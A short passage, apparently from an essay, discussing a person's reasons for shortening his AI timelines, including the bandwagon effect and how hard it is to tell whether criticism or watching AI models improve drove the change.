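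His last reason was that almost everyone else was moving towards shorter timelines. He tried to adjust for the bandwagon effect and still thought he should update substantially. But those people had seen the same new models and read many of the same arguments, so his account can't show how much of the change came from criticism and how much from watching AI improve.
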